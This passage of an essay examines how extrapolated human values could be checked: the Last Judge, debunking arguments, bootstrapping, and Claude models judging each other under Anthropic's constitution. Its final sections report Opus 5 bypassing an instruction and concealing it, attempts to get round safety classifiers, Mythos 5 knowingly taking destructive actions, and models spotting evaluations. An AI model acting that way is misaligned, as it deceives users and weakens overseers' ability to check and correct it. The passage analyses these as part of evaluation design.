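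Dearnaley's proposal still relies on extrapolation. He expects the AI to ask what to do about evolved values that now harm people, such as the love of sugar and fat. It could respect them as they are or follow the values people would have if they had evolved for the modern world. He says evolutionary psychology doesn't really settle which. His own answer is "rather CEV-like": the AI should discuss with people what they would say if they knew more, thought faster and were more evolved, though perhaps without taking this all the way. Humans would again have to choose how far to go. Maximizing fitness alone would mean encouraging men to spend their spare time donating to sperm banks, and nobody proposes building an AI to do that.

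### When an explanation undermines a value

Explaining our values by evolution can also weaken our reasons for holding them. In Dale and Saad's example, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street argues that natural selection affected our values in much the same way. Parents who cared about their children left more descendants, whether or not it is an independent moral truth that children matter. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a process unaffected by such truths had led us to them.

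This strengthens Goetz's doubt. He observed that people would approve of their values whatever those values were, and Street explains how people came to have their present values without appealing to their being right. But she is arguing against the idea that moral truths are independent of anyone's attitudes. She holds instead that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who do the valuing. Dale and Saad compare this with etiquette, where nobody thinks that table manners are mistaken because a different history would have produced different ones.

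Street's position suits CEV rather well, since both let the answer depend on where people start. Dale and Saad doubt that it offers complete protection. The theory that morality depends on attitudes does not itself depend on anyone's attitudes for its truth, and the people who find it convincing have evolved minds. Particular beliefs also remain at risk. For example, someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong might drop the belief after learning where it came from. If morality depends on what survives informed reflection, the evolutionary facts then count against that belief.

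CEV would have to predict such changes, because people who "knew more" would know about evolution. In Dale and Saad's most worrying example, an AI is trained to accept good arguments against speciesism, which trace it to tribal instincts. The AI might then use the same reasoning to discard warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family. They recommend that AIs err on the side of changing their values too little, since a mistaken change in a powerful system could be catastrophic.

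Love and humour may be harder to debunk than they look. Evolution explains why a father loves his own daughter, but he doesn't have to believe that she matters more than other children from every point of view. If his reason for loving her is that she is his daughter, learning the evolutionary explanation doesn't remove that reason. Few people think a joke would be funny in a universe without anyone to laugh. Street's argument most threatens the belief that a universe full of love and jokes would be better than one full of heaps independently of anyone's point of view, which is what Goetz wanted to be able to say.

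### Standards that nobody chose

Some proposals try to rely on something firmer than what people want. For example, *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) defends a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. A forecast's accuracy depends on what actually happens, whatever the forecaster's society prefers.

Kazeev and Phan admit that the decision to rely on external benchmarks comes from a tradition. They object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", yet they describe their own floor of accuracy, honesty and competence as capturing what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. Even competence requires a human choice of what to measure. They note that an educational recommendation could be scored on earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and they leave that choice to the user. Their main argument for the floor is that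 almost any set of goals needs it. But the floor would also help Pebblesorters, a fictional species that cares only about making correct heaps of pebbles, build better heaps, so it can't be used to distinguish good goals from bad ones.

Another approach is to give equal weight to the preferences of everyone, human or not. Carlsmith sees why this appeals to people who don't believe in moral truths and don't want to impose their own arbitrary will on the world. He thinks the idea breaks down when applied to merely possible people, paperclip maximisers and especially sadists. If enough Pebblesorters existed, it would require us to help them build their heaps of pebbles. To leave out the sadists, someone would have to judge which preferences deserve to count.

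A moral realist can answer Goetz directly. If love is good and heaps are worthless whatever anyone thinks, people are right and Pebblesorters are wrong. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers telling an AI to do whatever is morally right and leaving it to find out what that is. If extrapolated humanity turned out to be wicked, this could succeed where CEV would fail. If there were no moral truths, the AI could fall back on CEV.

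Arbital objects to one kind of moral realism, which holds that right acts carry an invisible tag that our minds somehow detect. We would have no obvious reason to care about such tags, and moving one onto a murder wouldn't make the murder good. Many realists would agree, since they think an act's rightness depends on what the act does and so couldn't be moved to another act on its own.

Under moral realism, the AI still needs human judgement to learn what "morally right" refers to, because its evidence is how people use the words. Bostrom also worries that morality might demand sacrificing everyone alive to create as much pleasure as possible. He therefore considers a milder instruction that gives human wishes a further role, under which the AI would do what humanity's CEV preferred among the options that morality permits.

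Realism allows that all of humanity could be wrong about value even after perfect reflection, a possibility that Yudkowsky's definition excludes. If we were wrong, an AI might discover the truth and tell us. But if it reported that nothing matters except heaps containing a prime number of objects, nearly everyone would conclude that it was malfunctioning, even though it might be correct.

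## Checking the result with the judgement it was learned from

People who rejected a report that favoured prime-numbered heaps would be relying on their own sense of what matters, which the learner was built to copy. So would people who welcomed a report because it left room for love and humour. Applied to testing, the circularity objection is that such a check is worthless because it compares human judgement with a copy of itself.

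But people often check copies of their own work. A woman who dictates a letter will notice if the typist has put "Thursday" where she said "Tuesday". If she misremembered the day of the meeting, though, she will sign the letter with the wrong day in it. Similarly, Nora can tell the learner that it has misread her silence during joke B, but if she is wrong about how much cruelty matters, she will probably approve a report that repeats her mistake.

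### What approval is worth

Suppose a learner's report has an even chance of being right, and a judge approves 95 per cent of right reports and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100 right reports and 100 wrong ones, she would approve 115, of which 95 are right. Her approval therefore raises the probability that a report is right from 50 per cent to about 83 per cent.

Now suppose she shares most of the learner's errors and approves 90 per cent of wrong reports. She then approves 95 right reports and 90 wrong ones, so the probability that an approved report is right rises only to about 0.51. Her approval multiplies the odds that a report is right by 95/20, or 4.75, in the first case and by 95/90, or about 1.06, in the second.

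Neither calculation depends on where the judge got her standards. A common source makes shared errors more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Two thermometers from the same factory can check each other well if their faults are random, but not if the factory printed every scale two degrees too low.

Adding judges helps only if their errors differ. If two judges of the better kind make independent mistakes and both approve, the probability rises to about 0.96. If the judges always make the same mistakes, it stays at 0.83 no matter how many are added, even if they include all of humanity.

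A present-day judge would be much better at catching some errors than others.

| Error in the report | Example | Would a present judge notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading a person | The learner takes Nora's straight face for dislike | Probably, because Nora can say so |
| Biased extrapolation | Every modelled person reads the satirist's memoir first | Only if she sees the results of other orders |
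| Omission | The report leaves out a massacre | Only if she thinks to ask |
| A mistake nearly everyone makes | The report keeps a cruelty that people now think normal | Probably not |

### The Last Judge

In 2004 Yudkowsky considered letting the programmers look at the extrapolated outcome before they irrevocably started the AI. Alternatively, they could appoint a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. He wasn't sure a judge was necessary, and he warned that setting one up safely would be hard.

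The judge may answer only yes or no because of Yudkowsky's rule that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If she could order changes, the future would depend on her wishes, or on those of whoever appointed her. When a correspondent worried that a majority might coerce a minority, Yudkowsky replied that a Last Judge with an off switch was the most anyone could add. A drawback of the rule is that a judge who sees exactly what is wrong with a report can't tell anyone how to fix it.

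Yudkowsky's more general safety rule is to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. Before starting the AI, programmers would have to verify that it was significantly better than they were at checking whether a Friendly AI works sensibly. They could test this by planting faults in trial versions and comparing how many the AI found with how many they found. The same experiment would measure how often a human judge approves wrong reports, the most important number in the calculation above. But programmers can plant only faults they can think of, so they would learn little about the mistakes everyone makes.

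### Judging the year 2000 from 1800

Yudkowsky sees a danger both in checking the result and in not checking it. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He is certain that however good humanity's future is, something about it will horrify people today, because improvement involves change. Letting people today check the result would therefore let them veto moral progress. But without a check, the programmers would be trusting their procedure blindly.

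The veto can block progress or, worse, favour wrong reports over right ones. Suppose half of all reports are right, and a judge from 1800 approves 30 per cent of the right ones, because they contain things that shock her, and 60 per cent of the wrong ones, because they look familiar. Only a third of the reports she approves are right, so her approval is evidence against a report. Her rejection is weak evidence for it, since 70 of every 110 reports she rejects are right. But nobody in 1800 could have known this about her.

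Yudkowsky gives a hard case about infants. An AI that granted each individual's own wish might extrapolate a baby's mind without steering it towards becoming an ordinary human being, because that destiny is in the parents' minds, not the baby's. The Last Judge would see the bereft parents weeping, and would also read the future's scholarly justifications for what had happened to their children. Yudkowsky thinks this outcome would be a mistake, but he admits that if he wrote down ten such questions, he wouldn't answer them all correctly.

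He also imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are competent and cautious enough to build a working CEV. He would advise them not to check that humanity ends up Muslim, because they might discover that everyone becomes an atheist and be tempted to interfere. They would presumably give him the corresponding advice. Vetoing a result feels the same whether the veto catches an error or protects a prejudice.

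Yudkowsky points out that saying no before the AI starts leaves humanity no worse off. This is a good reason to have an off switch, though it assumes that waiting is safe. But he expected careless projects to destroy the world if nobody built a safe AI first. Saying yes is riskier because it may be irreversible. Even if an approved report has a 0.83 probability of being right, about one approved report in six is wrong.

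### Trying again after a rejection

If the judge says no, Yudkowsky would let the programmers try something else. They might extrapolate an idealised generic human, perhaps with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of exceptionally nice people. He would limit them to about three attempts, and thinks a team that went through sixteen would be incompetent. He calls it gerrymandering to search through acceptable solutions for one that suits you especially well.

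There is also a statistical reason to limit the number of attempts, because each rejection is evidence that the team is poor and its later reports are less likely to be right. Suppose the programmers are equally likely to be a good team, whose reports are right 90 per cent of the time, or a poor one, whose reports are right 10 per cent of the time. If the better judge approves the first report, the probability that it is right is 0.83. If she rejects the first and approves the second, the probability is 0.57. It falls to 0.40 for a third report approved after two rejections, and to 0.35 for a sixteenth approved after fifteen. If every attempt had the same even chance of being right, it would stay at 0.83 however many rejections came first. This supports Yudkowsky's advice that programmers whose first attempt fails should rethink their whole strategy before trying again.

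These figures assume that the programmers don't tailor their reports to the judge. Suppose they guess that she rejected a future because its children looked miserable, and they adjust the procedure until the children in the report are smiling. They may have made the children happier, or they may have found a wrong future whose faults she can't see. If they keep adjusting until she approves, she will eventually approve a future whether or not it is right, so her approval will no longer be evidence that it is.

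At that point the judge's taste has replaced humanity's volition as the specification, and the programmers could have just asked her what future she would like. A limit on attempts slows this down, since sixteen attempts would give the programmers 4 bits of influence instead of the 1.6 that Yudkowsky allows. But it can't stop them from anticipating her taste before their first attempt.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

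Epistemologists call an extreme version of this problem bootstrapping. In an example Jonathan Vogel published in 2000, a driver named Roxanne checks her fuel gauge much as the woman with the cup and the dog checked her eyes. Each day she reads the gauge, believes the tank is as full as it indicates, and concludes that the gauge was right. After ten days she decides it must be reliable.

Roxanne has learned nothing about the gauge, because she would have recorded ten successes even if the needle had been stuck. Vogel used her to criticise reliabilism, the theory that a belief's standing depends on the reliability of the process that produced it. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* discusses a basic version, on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and the believer has no evidence against it. If the gauge happens to work, Roxanne's beliefs about the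 tank and about what the gauge reads are both justified on this version. She then reasons from a track record in the ordinary way, so her conclusion seems to be justified too.

Stewart Cohen raised a related problem in 2002. You see a table that looks red and conclude that it is red. If it is red, it isn't a white table under red lights, so you seem to have ruled out trick lighting without checking the lamps. One solution is to say that nobody learns anything from a gauge, or from their eyes, until they know that the source is reliable. But that leads back to the problem of the criterion, so many philosophers look for another solution.

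Programmers would repeat Roxanne's mistake of checking a fuel gauge against its own readings if they had the learner predict the Last Judge's verdict and counted the prediction as a check. A living judge is better because she can disagree with the learner, whereas Roxanne's method could never have revealed a mismatch. The judge and the learner may still be wrong in the same way because of an error in a source they share.

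Roxanne could check her gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank. The closest equivalent for a learner is to predict how Nora will react to a joke she hasn't heard, or how a month of reading will change her view of cruel jokes, and have the programmers compare the prediction with what happens. This would test recovery and short extrapolations quite well. But nobody can observe how Nora would turn out after fifty years of growth under conditions that will never exist, and a learner that is accurate over a month may be badly wrong over fifty years.

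### Claude and its constitution

Anthropic has a milder form of this problem with its Claude language models. It trains them partly on a long statement of the values it wants them to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is, by its own account, the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, and its credits name "several Claude models" among the authors. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude also uses the document to produce training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible responses, which can help train later versions. A new model therefore learns what the constitution means partly from an older model's reading of it.

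If an older model interpreted the passages on honesty as allowing flattering half-truths, it would rank flattering answers highly, and a newer model would learn to give them. If Anthropic then used a third Claude model to grade the newer one for honesty, that model might give it full marks.

Anthropic does use Claude models as graders. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an audit with about 3,200 sessions for each model tested. In each session, an investigator model uses one of about 1,600 mostly handwritten scenarios to try to draw out bad behaviour. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen points, including clear violations of the letter or spirit of the constitution. The investigators were a version of Opus 4.8 without safeguards and a model from Anthropic's Mythos line, and the judge was Mythos 5. Opus 5 had the best overall alignment scores of the models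 compared.

Mythos 5 thus scored another model above itself, which is some evidence against simple favouritism. Anthropic also says that its tests don't reuse the tools, prompts or detailed scenarios from training, apart from marked exceptions. This guards against a model that has only learned to pass particular tests, but changing the scenarios wouldn't expose a misreading that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 share.

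*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's report on the previous Opus model, makes the same point about an earlier judge. Opus 4.7 scored its successor, Opus 4.8, on how well it followed the constitution. Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might inherit the judge's biases, and tested whether Opus 4.7 gave higher marks when told that the work was Claude's. The critique argues that this test detects favouritism but not errors the two models share. This is correct, because a judge that misreads a rule will misapply it whether or not it is told the work is Claude's.

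### Evidence from outside the reading

Anthropic also has evidence that doesn't depend on a Claude model's reading of the constitution. Some of it comes from monitoring staff use of Opus 5, which tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. In one case, its instructions prohibited using a certain kind of command to fetch web pages. It reasoned that the rule didn't cover its situation, used the command and didn't tell the user. The written reasoning alone might have passed for an honest mistake, but when Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, the output included "deceptive" and "dishonest". These translations are only suggestive, since the tool may be wrong.

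Mythos 5, the judge in the audit, has a related fault. Anthropic's study of its internal activity indicated that it sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while aware that they are transgressive. It may still be a good judge of such actions, since a model can recognise a violation that it would commit itself. It would be more worrying if the model broke rules without realising it, because it would probably miss the same violations in a transcript.

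People who tried Opus 5 before its release complained that it made overconfident claims, sometimes based on invented data, and later retracted them. Anthropic also had Mythos 5 compare a near-final draft of its alignment assessment with internal discussions and records. Mythos 5 judged the draft honest, but said that it understated measurements of these confident claims and retractions, and that it failed to discuss how Opus 5 behaves when directing other AI agents. Anthropic revised the draft in response. A reviewer from the same family of models can therefore find real faults, at least when it has records to compare a text with.

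The critique of the Opus 4.8 system card reports that two outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs, ran evaluations similar to Anthropic's on a smaller set of scenarios. In a simulated retail business, Andon Labs didn't find the problematic behaviour it had seen in earlier models. The Institute found that Opus 4.8, when asked, could tell evaluations from real use with 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 68 per cent for Opus 4.7. This weakens the evidence from behavioural tests, whoever runs them, because a model that can recognise a test may behave better in it than in real use.

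Most of this evidence is about conduct, so a subtle misreading of the constitution could go undetected. Anthropic could look for one by asking people who had no part in the training to score the same transcripts, then examining the cases where they disagree with the judge model. The critique recommends a more diverse set of judges for this reason. These people would catch errors that only Claude models make, but not errors they share with the constitution's human authors.

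Askell and colleagues expect some of their views to look misguided or even deeply wrong in retrospect, and they plan to keep revising the document. They also warn that imperfect training could unintentionally give a Claude model harmful values. They therefore ask Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. Repeated correction of this kind gives Anthropic far more than 1.6 bits of influence, which Yudkowsky would forbid in a CEV. Anthropic can accept this more easily because it openly chooses Claude's values and doesn't claim to discover what humanity wants. It can also learn from mistakes discovered after a model's release, whereas the Last Judge would have to decide before anyone had lived in the future she was approving.
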